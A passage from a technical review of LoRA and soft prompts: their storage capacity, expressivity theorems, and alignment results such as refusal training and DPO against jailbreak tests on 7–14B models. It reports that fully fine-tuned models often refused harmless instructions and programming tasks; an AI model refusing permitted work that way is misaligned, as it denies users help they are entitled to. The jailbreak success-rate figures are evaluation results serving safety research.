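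Even that low capacity would be enough for many classification datasets. At 0.19 bits per parameter, the 100-token prompt that Lester and colleagues used on T5-Small could store nearly 10,000 bits, while the labels for MRPC's 3,700 training pairs contain at most 3,700 bits. If the rate is similar on T5, limited storage does not explain why soft prompts do badly on small models with small datasets.

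The researchers also compared demonstrations with rewards by training the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, once with supervised training and once with GRPO. At equal accuracy, the adapter had stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples under supervised training as under GRPO. In another test, they planted secret numbers in the answers to some examples. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a secret and so had no reward to learn from. Rewards can reinforce only what the model already produces at least occasionally, so this kind of training is closely related to elicitation.

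### Why the count does not explain the effect of model size

The capacity account explains why a small adapter can be enough, but not why a larger base model should need a smaller one. The information in a reward has the same upper bound whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 70 billion.

Trained parameters also do not clearly store more when the base model is larger. Tan and colleagues measured 3.40 bits per trained parameter for rank-16 LoRA on models with 2.2 million and 8.1 million parameters. With shorter training, rank-1 LoRA stored 2.22 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. LoRA stored slightly more on a randomly initialised model than on a pretrained one, once the researchers let training adjust the overall scale of the random model's outputs.

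Demonstrations can contain less information for a larger base model, because it already predicts them better. If a small model starts with a loss of 1.2 bits per token and a large one with 0.8, the same dataset contains a third less information for the large model. By this estimate, the large model's adapter could be a third smaller, a modest reduction.

The amount of information a reward provides depends on how often the model succeeds. Before training, Kulkarni and colleagues measured sampled accuracies of 8.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 43.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. At those rates, a right-or-wrong reward gives at most 0.43 bits per answer to the smaller model and 0.99 to the larger. This may help explain why small models improve slowly, but not why they would need larger adapters, because the smaller model has less to store and should need a smaller adapter.

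At a fixed rank, a wider model's adapter also has more capacity:

| Base model | Rank-1 LoRA parameters | Share of the model | Capacity at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 550,000 | 0.11% | 1.1 million bits |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.15 million | 0.08% | 2.3 million bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 million | 0.04% | 6 million bits |

If a researcher trains rank-1 LoRA on all three models with 3 million bits of demonstrations, the two smaller adapters may run out of capacity while the largest does not. The resulting difference in performance would look like an effect of base model size, even though it came from adapter capacity. Rank 5 on the 0.5B model, with 2.75 million parameters, would match rank 1 on the 8B model more fairly. This difference in capacity matters less for reward training, where even the smallest adapter here could store over three times the 320,000 bits in the MATH example.

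### Is enough capacity enough?

Some supervised results fit the count well. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, trained LoRA adapters to write up clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to trail full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Those examples contain about 30 million output tokens. By the count, the limit for a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B would fall between rank 4, which can store 24 million bits, and rank 8, which can store 48 million. A different model width or loss per token would change that limit.

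Larger datasets give a harder test. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, both by continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text and by supervised training on demonstrations. The code score is the percentage of HumanEval's 164 programming problems solved, and the mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K:

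| Training | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| Code, demonstrations, 4 passes | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Mathematics, demonstrations, 4 passes | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

On this model, LoRA has about 2.5 million parameters per rank. At 2 bits per parameter, rank 256 can store about 1.3 billion bits, far less than 20 billion tokens contain, which is consistent with LoRA's poor results in continued pretraining. The mathematics demonstrations are also consistent with this estimate. Their 103 million tokens are more than rank 16 can store (80 million bits) but well within the capacity of rank 64 (320 million bits).

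The code demonstrations do not fit this pattern, because rank 64 scored eight points below rank 256 even though they have only 73 million tokens. Training settings may explain some of the gap. Biderman and colleagues found that high ranks did much better when the scaling constant α was twice the rank, while Thinking Machines Lab kept α at 32 and could not improve on it.

The experiment closest to alignment in "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" used Tülu-v2-mix, a set of about 326,000 conversations and other demonstrations. On a test of 80 conversations graded by GPT-4, every LoRA rank scored within one standard error of full fine-tuning. After four passes through the data, rank 16 scored 6.00 and full fine-tuning 5.84, compared with 2.74 for the base model. A test with so few conversations could easily miss a small difference. Rank 16 did less well on mathematics, which suggests that learning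 a conversational style takes less capacity than learning specialised skills.

In one case, LoRA did much worse than full fine-tuning even though the adapter had ample capacity for the training data. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow multi-step procedures, using 2,700 conversations about insurance claims. Another language model judged task success, scoring rank-128 LoRA 2.10 and full fine-tuning 4.47. Even at 5,000 tokens per conversation, the data would contain only 13.5 million tokens, while an adapter of this rank has hundreds of millions of parameters. A lack of storage therefore can't explain the gap, though an unsuitable learning rate could.

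Replications in reinforcement learning mostly support the claim that low ranks are enough. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the company's training software, reports that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning's reward curve in a 500-step run on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. A smaller project, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, found that the two methods performed equally well on Qwen3-4B with little training data. Li and colleagues cite a study closer to alignment, in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B with rewards based on human preferences.

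In a more detailed replication, *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found that extra capacity can hurt performance. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 hard mathematics problems. Rank-1 LoRA scored 79.3% and full fine-tuning 77.3%, but rank 64 scored 73.1% and rank 128 collapsed to 4.7%. Doubling the batch size to 128 lowered the rank-64 score further, to 8.7%. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse at rank 128 on the same base model.

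Unlike the other experiment, Kazakov and Javat's used the same learning rate and a single pass through the data for every rank, so its high-rank results may reflect poor settings rather than a general limit. Full fine-tuning also varied between runs, averaging 73.2% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so rank 1's two-point lead in one run is weak evidence that it performs better.

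Their other results show that an adapter with spare capacity can still fall short of full fine-tuning, even when trained with rewards. In a single-seed comparison on a set of logic puzzles, rank-8 LoRA solved 11.8% and full fine-tuning 19.1%, although the adapter had 22 million parameters and training provided only roughly 80,000 bits. On the hard mathematics problems, the best LoRA reached 2.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 79.3% on Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size with more than twice as much pretraining. Rewards provide little information when a model almost never finds a correct answer, whatever the size of its adapter.

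### Equal scores can hide different changes

Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning score the same on the task they trained for, they may differ in how well they preserve the model's other abilities. Biderman and colleagues measured this by averaging scores on three tests of common sense and science. Rank-256 LoRA reached about 50% on HumanEval after four passes through the code demonstrations, and full fine-tuning reached it after eight. At those points, LoRA averaged 63.1 on the other tests and full fine-tuning averaged 44.6. The difference was much smaller after training on mathematics.

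LoRA does not completely prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), models trained with ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial amount of their earlier ability. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered for that ability recovered about four percentage points.

The weight changes also differ. Biderman and colleagues analysed full fine-tuning during continued pretraining on code, and found that capturing 90% of the variance in the weight change required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA typically uses. They point out that a low-rank solution could still exist, even if full fine-tuning tends not to find it.

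*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular value decompositions of weight matrices before and after training. LoRA often introduced strong new directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix. The paper calls these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and they became rarer in LoRA at very high ranks.

To test whether these directions cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In one Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, this reversed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that the new directions were responsible. With a high learning rate, LoRA could cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning, even though it was no more accurate on the new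 task.

A tie in win rate between LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore does not show that they preserved the same knowledge or earlier safety training. The risk that they differ may grow when training has several stages. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA into the weights before starting the next. The new directions that LoRA introduced into the weights accumulated, and LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, especially at low ranks. A developer who merges one adapter after training on demonstrations and another after preference optimisation could face the same problem, though none of these studies tested that sequence.

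## What soft prompts and adapters can change in a frozen model

A trained module can have enough parameters to store its training data and still be unable to make the change a task requires. Soft prompts and LoRA leave different parts of the model frozen, no matter how long they are trained. Researchers have stated several of these limits precisely, though mostly for models much simpler than the ones developers align.

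### One added vector in an attention layer

Take one attention head and one position in the input. Let sⱼ be the match score between that position's query and the key of token j. The token's attention weight is

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Now put one trained vector in front of the input, with score s₀ and value v₀. Its weight is

λ = exp(s₀) / (Z + exp(s₀))

The scores of the input tokens stay the same, because their queries and keys come from frozen matrices. Only the denominator grows, so token j now has the weight

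exp(sⱼ) / (Z + exp(s₀)) = (1 − λ)wⱼ

Every input token loses the same fraction of its weight. Averaging the values with these new weights turns the head's old output h into the mixture given earlier for deep prompts:

h′ = (1 − λ)h + λv₀

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows that a prompt cannot change the relative attention among the input tokens in the layer where it acts. If one token gets three times as much attention as another before training, it still does afterwards.

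A small example shows what this permits. Suppose an input has two tokens with exp(s) equal to 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Their values are (4, 0) and (0, 4), which gives the output (3, 1). The task requires the opposite weights, and therefore the output (1, 3). A prompt vector with exp(s₀) = 4 takes half of the attention, and if its value is (−1, 5), the new output is

0.5 × (3, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 5) = (1, 3)

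The prompt produces the right answer for this input without changing the 3:1 ratio. But suppose a second input has the same query and keys, with the two values swapped. Its old output is (1, 3) and its target is (3, 1), but the prompt gives (0, 4). No prompt vector works for both inputs. Since λ and v₀ are the same for both, the difference between the two new outputs is always (1 − λ) times the old difference. To reach both targets, that difference would have to change sign, but 1 − λ is never negative. A longer prompt has the same problem, because the average of its values depends only on the query, which the two inputs share.

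LoRA can solve this with a rank-1 update to the key matrix. If the update is ucᵀ, it adds

(q · u)(c · xⱼ) / √d_k

to the score of token j, where q is the query and xⱼ is the token's hidden state. Suppose c · xⱼ is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second in both inputs. If training sets (q · u)/√d_k to ln 9, exp(s) for the second token rises from 1 to 9. The weights become 0.25 and 0.75, and both outputs are correct.

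Petrov and colleagues confirmed the restriction in the first layer of LLaMA. They also found that trained prompts use little of their available range. A prompt of p vectors could in principle shift the output in up to p independent directions, depending on how each input divides its attention among them, but in practice that division hardly varied between inputs. The researchers suspect that this is because each vector must both attract attention through its key and supply a useful value, and these requirements conflict.

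### Effects on later layers

The next layer receives altered hidden states, so its attention pattern can change. Ignore the feed-forward network, skip connections and normalisation, and let μ be the prompt's value in the first layer. Position i then passes on (1 − λᵢ)hᵢ + λᵢμ. If M combines the next layer's query and key matrices, the score between positions i and j is proportional to

(1 − λᵢ)(1 − λⱼ) hᵢᵀMhⱼ + λᵢ(1 − λⱼ) μᵀMhⱼ + λⱼ(1 − λᵢ) hᵢᵀMμ + λᵢλⱼ μᵀMμ

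The first term is the old score, scaled down. Each of the others compares the prompt's value with a single position or with itself. A prompt can therefore draw more attention to tokens of a certain kind, but the frozen M still determines how the contents of two positions match. Full fine-tuning and LoRA can change M itself. This is evidence of a limit in deeper models but doesn't prove one, because the calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks, which can turn a simple shift into something more complicated.

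To see whether the restriction matters in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of digits and then adapted them with deep prompts:

| Pretraining | New task | Deep prompt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% | 85%, full fine-tuning |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Any one of the four | 90% to 98% | |
| The same four tasks | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% | |
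| The same four tasks | Replace each digit by its number of occurrences | 0% to 1% | 92%, rank-1 LoRA |

The model pretrained only to sort in ascending order had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prompt could not reverse that. The model pretrained on four tasks had separate attention heads for small digits, large digits and reading in order. Without a prompt, it performed each task about a quarter of the time, and a single prompt vector per layer was enough to select one.

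The counting task is the most informative comparison because the LoRA had exactly as many parameters as a 12-vector prompt. The LoRA changed only the feed-forward matrices, so the query and key matrices stayed frozen under both methods. Frozen attention matrices alone therefore do not explain the prompt's failure. The feed-forward updates could change what later attention layers received in ways the prompt could not. Li and colleagues point out that prompts do not directly adapt the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models store factual knowledge.

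Deep prompts also came close to full fine-tuning on BERT-large in *P-Tuning v2*, even though they have the same restriction within each layer. The attention patterns from pretraining were evidently good enough for most of those tasks. The restriction therefore can't be the whole reason soft prompts do badly on small models.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a related distinction through probability. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its pretraining data, so that a prompt works as evidence about which task is at hand. In general form, with τ a task and s the prompt, such a predictor computes

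P(y | x, s) = Σ_τ P(τ | x, s) P(y | x, τ)

A prompt can move probability from one task to another, as in the four-task experiment, but it cannot add a task whose prior probability is zero. Genewein and colleagues conclude that only tuning the weights can overcome some limits of prompting. This argument applies most strictly to text prompts, because a soft prompt need not resemble anything in the pretraining data.

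### Datasets that no prompt can fit

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved a similar failure for a complete transformer layer, including its feed-forward network. They used a dataset of two examples that end in the same token but require different outputs at that token. Attention from that token to the prompt adds a vector whose direction depends only on the token and the prompt, so the direction is the same in both examples. They chose the rest of the inputs so that no single direction works for both targets, which means that no prompt of any length can fit both examples.

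The theorem assumes a single layer with full-rank query, key and value matrices, and a feed-forward network that maps only a limited set of vectors to each output. It requires only a minimum width, and a width of 4 is enough if the product of the spectral norms of the two feed-forward matrices is less than 1. In an experiment at width 10, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point stopped reducing the error, while rank-2 LoRA on the feed-forward network reduced it almost to zero.

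In a second theorem, Wang and colleagues construct, for any single-layer transformer of width d, datasets of n examples, with n smaller than d, that take at least n prompt vectors, or nd parameters, to memorise. LoRA can memorise n examples with a number of parameters proportional to nd, provided the feed-forward network has at least n hidden neurons, so a wider layer can memorise more examples this way. The theorem does not establish that LoRA needs fewer parameters, because both counts are proportional to nd, though the count for prompts is only a minimum.

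A deeper model is invertible, meaning that different inputs never give identical outputs, if a small change in the input to any attention or feed-forward part always produces a smaller change in its output. No prompt can then make the model fit a dataset in which two inputs share an output. Whether this condition holds depends on the size of the weights and hidden states, not on the number of layers, so large prompt vectors can break it. When the researchers tuned a prompt for LLaMA-7B on RTE, its norm kept rising until the training loss levelled off. They interpreted this as the prompt compensating for its limited capacity, though a rising norm could have other causes.

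### Frozen models that a prompt can make do anything

Wang and colleagues also proved a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. For a fixed L and any error ε, there is a transformer that can be prompted to approximate, to within ε, any function from sequences to sequences whose output changes at most L times as fast as its input.

The proof divides the inputs and outputs into a grid and numbers every possible mapping between grid points. With two input values and ten steps for each, the grid has 100 points and there are 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, mappings. The prompt is the number of the mapping the model should carry out, which in this case can be written in 200 digits. The frozen model must be able to decode every one of these numbers. Each of its layers has only two attention heads and four feed-forward neurons, but a smaller ε requires more layers.

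*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by Petrov, Torr and Bibi, removes the need for a larger model as the allowed error ε shrinks, because a longer prompt is enough. One attention head with a deep prompt can approximate any continuous function on a sphere. Each prompt vector stores a location in its key and the desired output in its value. The match between query and key measures closeness on the sphere, so each input attends mainly to the nearest prompt vectors. For functions of whole sequences, the model's depth must grow in proportion to sequence length.

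This construction is consistent with the attention formula. With several prompt vectors, v₀ becomes a weighted average that depends on the query, and the prompt can take nearly all of the attention. The prompt can then apply almost any function to the content of one position. It cannot change how positions share information with each other in a single layer, so longer sequences need more layers.

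The model's width can matter too. Petrov and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which a single soft prompt vector specifies the reply to every possible one-token input. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 10 billion such mappings, and a prompt of one ordinary token could select at most ten of them. The vector is a lookup table with one number per token, so this construction requires the model's width to equal its vocabulary size. LLaMA-7B is too narrow for it, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

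More recent work extends these existence results. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that even one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt. Doing so involves a trade-off between the prompt's length, the size of its vectors and the model's width. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

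### Why the two kinds of theorem are compatible

The theorems make their claims about different sets of models. With g for the frozen model, f for the target function and P for the prompt, they have these forms:

- Wang and colleagues' universality result: for every ε there is a g such that, for every f, some P works.
- Petrov and colleagues' universality result: there is a g such that, for every ε and every f, some P works.
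- A limit on a given model: for this g, there is an f such that no P works.

The universality results apply to frozen weights that the researchers chose, but a developer has to use the weights that pretraining produced. Petrov and colleagues (2023) gave the extreme example of a model without skip connections in which a feed-forward matrix contains only zeros. This model loses all information about its input, and no prompt can recover it. Pretrained models fall somewhere between this example and a model built for prompting.

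In October 2023 the researchers called soft and deep prompts "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but in their April 2024 revision they changed this to "potentially less expressive". In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov recounts that he looked for two functions that no single transformer could perform under different prompts, failed to find any, and ended up proving the opposite. He leaves open whether gradient descent can produce a universal model, and whether models pretrained on internet text are universal. His transformer constructions also scale inputs freely, which normalisation in real models hinders. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that earlier universality studies used synthetic weights designed for prompt tuning, and analyses an arbitrary transformer instead.

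### The rank LoRA needs

For LoRA, the distance between the frozen model and the target enters the theorem directly. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, start with a purely linear network of L layers, each with a square matrix Wₗ of width D. The target is a single matrix W̄, and the error matrix is

E = W̄ − W_L ⋯ W₁

An update of rank R in each layer can change the product by a matrix of rank at most RL. Under mild conditions on the matrices, the best achievable error is

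σ_{RL+1}(E)

that is, the largest singular value of E left over once the updates have removed the RL largest. Suppose E has singular values 8, 4, 2 and 1. Rank-1 LoRA on a two-layer network leaves an error of 2, while on a four-layer network it leaves none. An exact match needs a rank of at least rank(E)/L, rounded up. A frozen model that is already close to the target, or that differs from it in only a few directions, needs a lower rank.

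Zeng and Lee extend this to feed-forward networks with the common ReLU activation, where LoRA can also change the biases. To match any smaller target network of the same width exactly, it is enough to have

R ≥ D × (depth of target) / (depth of frozen model)

Here a larger base model seems to need a smaller adapter, but only if size means depth and only if "smaller" refers to rank. For a two-layer target of width 1,024, the formula gives:

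| Layers in the frozen model | Sufficient rank | Total LoRA parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 4.2 million |
| 8 | 256 | 4.2 million |
| 32 | 64 | 4.2 million |

The lower rank applies to more layers, so the total number of adapter weights stays the same, at twice the number of weights in the target network. Doubling the width of both networks doubles the rank and quadruples the total.

For transformers, Zeng and Lee show that LoRA on the attention matrices can match any target model of the same size with a rank of half the width, again under conditions on the matrices. At that rank, LoRA has as many parameters as the square matrices it adapts, so it doesn't reduce the number of trained parameters. But this rank is a worst-case figure for an arbitrary target. Rank-1 LoRA has matched full fine-tuning in several reinforcement learning experiments, so the useful targets there must be much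 easier to reach from the pretrained weights than an arbitrary model. If larger models start closer to those targets, the error matrix could explain part of the size trend, but nobody has measured it for the models in those comparisons. The theorems also prove only that a suitable adapter exists, not that training finds it.

### When short LoRA training resembles full fine-tuning

Zeng and Lee credit Malladi and colleagues (2023) with showing that LoRA is approximately equivalent to full fine-tuning in the "lazy" regime, where the weights move so little that the model's output changes almost linearly with them:

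f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output at the pretrained weights. As long as this holds, a gradient step on one example x′ changes the output for another example x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

This function, called a kernel, measures how far learning from one example carries over to another. Two training methods with the same kernel make the same predictions, apart from differences in learning rate.

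For a single weight matrix, write the gradient as a matrix G(x). LoRA starts with B at zero, so A has no gradient at first, and the gradient for B is G(x)Aᵀ, up to a constant. The two kernels are therefore

K_full = tr[G(x) G(x′)ᵀ]

K_LoRA = tr[G(x) AᵀA G(x′)ᵀ]

If the entries of A are random with mean zero and variance 1/r, AᵀA equals the identity matrix on average, so the kernels also agree on average. The typical error falls as 1/√r, so quadrupling the rank halves it. Errors from separate weight matrices should also partly cancel, so a deeper base model may come closer to full fine-tuning at the same rank. That last step is an inference from the formula, not a published finding.

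The kernel account fits one observation from Thinking Machines Lab, whose low-rank adapters followed full fine-tuning's learning curve at first and fell behind later. But running out of capacity would produce the same pattern. The approximation weakens as training continues, because the weights move further and A begins to change. It also does not predict how well either method learns, so the gap between them can be small simply because neither has improved the model much. The derivation does not apply to soft prompts, whose gradients are not random projections of the weight gradients.

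### What follows for alignment

None of these theorems is about alignment, so applying them to helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness is an inference. Most plausibly, a soft prompt's success depends on what information the task requires the model to combine. A soft prompt should be able to change tone, or make refusals more likely, if the frozen layers already detect the relevant features of a request. But recognising a disguised request may require linking words that the pretrained heads do not connect. LoRA can create such a link directly, while a prompt has to rely on existing links.

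Wang and colleagues' result on shared outputs is less of an obstacle to alignment than it may appear. Alignment training often requires the same reply, such as a standard refusal, to many different requests. An invertible model cannot give two inputs identical output vectors, but it can produce the same words from different vectors as long as the same tokens are most likely.

Petrov and colleagues made a stronger claim about safety in the first version of their paper. They argued that if prompts cannot create new behaviour, the success of adversarial prompts shows that alignment training masks undesirable skills instead of removing them. The conclusion may be right, but the argument requires that prompts cannot create new behaviour in deep pretrained models, and their later universality result leaves open whether that is true. In the revision they wrote only that prompts "might be unable"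 to steer a model towards new adversarial behaviours. A soft prompt trained for harmlessness leaves every pretrained weight unchanged, including those behind harmful abilities. LoRA can alter these weights, but a low rate of harmful answers after training would not show that it had removed the abilities.

Base model size may matter indirectly, because a model with more heads and layers can learn more attention patterns that a prompt could later select. The experiments with digit sequences support only part of this idea, because they varied the pretraining tasks but did not test whether a larger model learns more useful patterns from the same data.

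## Alignment results with adapters and soft prompts at different model sizes

Researchers who compare lightweight methods with full fine-tuning for alignment mostly test LoRA on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LoRA does best at teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, where rank 1 can be enough. Its results are more mixed for preference training and open-ended instruction following. Only a few studies compare several base model sizes in the same experiment.

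### Refusal training on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Learning to do this often undoes a model's earlier safety training. Developers can repeat the safety training afterwards, but the model then tends to reason less well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether doing the safety training with LoRA avoids this loss. They used two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, all open models distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

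Each training example paired a harmful request with a one-line thought that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. Full fine-tuning made five passes through the data, while LoRA made ten, using rank 1 and adapting only the feed-forward matrices. To measure safety, the researchers asked each model 310 policy-violating questions from the StrongREJECT test and had a separate safety classifier judge the answers. They measured reasoning with competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two programming tests.

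At all three sizes, LoRA made the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept its reasoning scores close to where they started, while full fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The pattern was the same on a second set of harmful questions. LoRA's results varied a little between models, with the 14B model losing some accuracy on programming, the 8B model losing some on mathematics, and the 7B model improving slightly. The results don't suggest a trend with size, but the largest model is only twice as big as the smallest, so the study could easily miss one.

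On the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and mathematics of any rank tested. Adapting one of the three feed-forward matrices in 16 middle layers often did as well as adapting it in all 48. At rank 1, an adapter on those 16 layers has about 300,000 trained parameters. The capacity account predicts that such small adapters are enough, because a dataset whose answers are nearly all the same contains little information to store.

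Full fine-tuning may damage reasoning less than these results suggest. LoRA and full fine-tuning both used a learning rate of 0.00005, but Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best rate is about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, so the rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models also lost some of their score by refusing innocent questions that they may have been able to answer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that these models often refused programming tasks unless the test forced them to begin with code. The training data contained no innocent requests, so nothing in it taught a model when to answer.

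### A small model where LoRA did not help

The same study includes one much smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which follows instructions but is not a reasoning model. After refusal training, the researchers measured its safety and its performance on three language-understanding tasks, COPA, MultiRC and CB. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and task performance.

This looks like an effect of size, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute it to the kind of ability that training has to preserve. Their argument uses a simplified model with a single weight matrix, which starts out perfect at a base task and then trains on a new one until it can improve no further. The relevant quantity is the stable rank of a matrix M with singular values σᵢ:

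sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 25/16, or about 1.6. The paper calls this intrinsic dimension, but it has nothing to do with d₉₀. If the new task needs an update of rank r_new and LoRA has rank r, at least as large, then under the paper's assumptions the loss on the base task is at most

C (r − r_new) / sr(M_base)

plus a negligible term. C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. On the new task's data, the base task's directions contribute only noise, so any rank left over after LoRA has learned the new task goes towards deleting the strongest of them. Full fine-tuning can delete all of them. With three ranks left over, the bound is 2.5% of C when the base task has a stable rank of 118.5, and 19% when it has a stable rank of 15.5. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suppose that reasoning has a high stable rank and instruction following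 a low one.

The theory does not explain the paper's own result well. Any new task needs a rank of at least 1, so a rank-1 LoRA has no spare rank. If the 1.5B experiment used the paper's default rank of 1, the theory predicts almost no damage. Rank-1 updates in many layers might together exceed what the task needs, but the theorem covers only one matrix. Another difficulty is that other researchers have had good results with LoRA on larger models that also follow instructions but do not specialise in reasoning. Size is therefore still a possible explanation, but the evidence is one small model, and two of its three ability tests have few questions.

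### Refusals and preferences on the same models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, obtained those better results with three instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared supervised training on refusals with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of harmless and harmful responses. Both methods used 4,000 examples of jailbreaks, requests disguised to get around safety training. They ran full fine-tuning both with and without 12,000 added general-purpose examples, but trained LoRA on the jailbreak examples alone.

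The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak, one of three jailbreak tests, and the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Mistral-7B, attacks | Mistral-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 18.3 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
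| Refusals, full, safety data | 0.1 | 67.2 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Refusals, full, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 15.3 | 63.4 | 29.4 | 55.5 |
| Refusals, LoRA, safety data | 7.8 | 69.5 | 0.5 | 53.5 | 7.2 | 53.4 |
| DPO, full, safety data | 16.0 | 70.0 | 6.5 | 11.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 30.0 | 70.5 | 21.2 | 55.0 | 37.2 | 53.0 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.4 | 70.2 | 11.2 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 55.1 |

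With refusal training on the same safety data, LoRA achieved 81% of full fine-tuning's reduction in successful attacks on Qwen, 98% on Llama and 87% on Mistral. It also preserved general ability much better. The MMLU scores of 6% and 9% after full fine-tuning are well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, which means that those models mostly failed to give a valid answer. Mou and colleagues checked the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless instructions, so full fine-tuning's near-perfect safety comes partly from refusing too much.

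LoRA did less well with DPO, where it achieved 44%, 60% and 29% of full fine-tuning's reduction in successful attacks. The figures for Llama and Mistral are hard to interpret because full DPO on safety data alone ruined both models' MMLU scores. Qwen is a fairer test because full DPO left its MMLU score almost unchanged. Full DPO cut successful attacks on Qwen to 16.0%, compared with 29.4% for LoRA, but it also lowered Qwen's score on a mathematics test by about five points, while LoRA did not. On Qwen, LoRA thus fell well short on safety when trained with a preference objective, although it nearly succeeded when trained on refusals.

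LoRA's limited storage is unlikely to explain its gap with full fine-tuning, since the choices in 4,000 preference pairs contain at most 4,000 bits. DPO changed the weights and hidden states less than refusal training did, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A higher learning rate or longer training might have narrowed the gap.

The two research groups disagree about rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 worked best on their 14B model, and in their theory any extra rank damages existing abilities. Mou and colleagues found that very small ranks did slightly more damage to general performance, while very large ones slightly reduced the gain in safety.

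### Why refusal training does less damage with LoRA

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to how its safety update acts on inputs that the original weights hardly use, so it doesn't affect other abilities. They compared the main input directions of each weight update with those of the original matrix, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA adapters for finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage.

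Other evidence makes this explanation doubtful. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA adds directions unlike those in the pretrained weights, but in their experiments these directions caused forgetting. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the idea more directly by removing the part of a trained LoRA update that overlapped with the strongest directions of the original weights. This improved the balance between safety and reasoning only modestly, and not on every test. It also made the model less safe until they scaled up the rest of the update, so the overlapping part had apparently contributed to safety.

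Small updates can also weaken safety training. Researchers have found that models often become less safe after ordinary fine-tuning, whether with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback at three sizes

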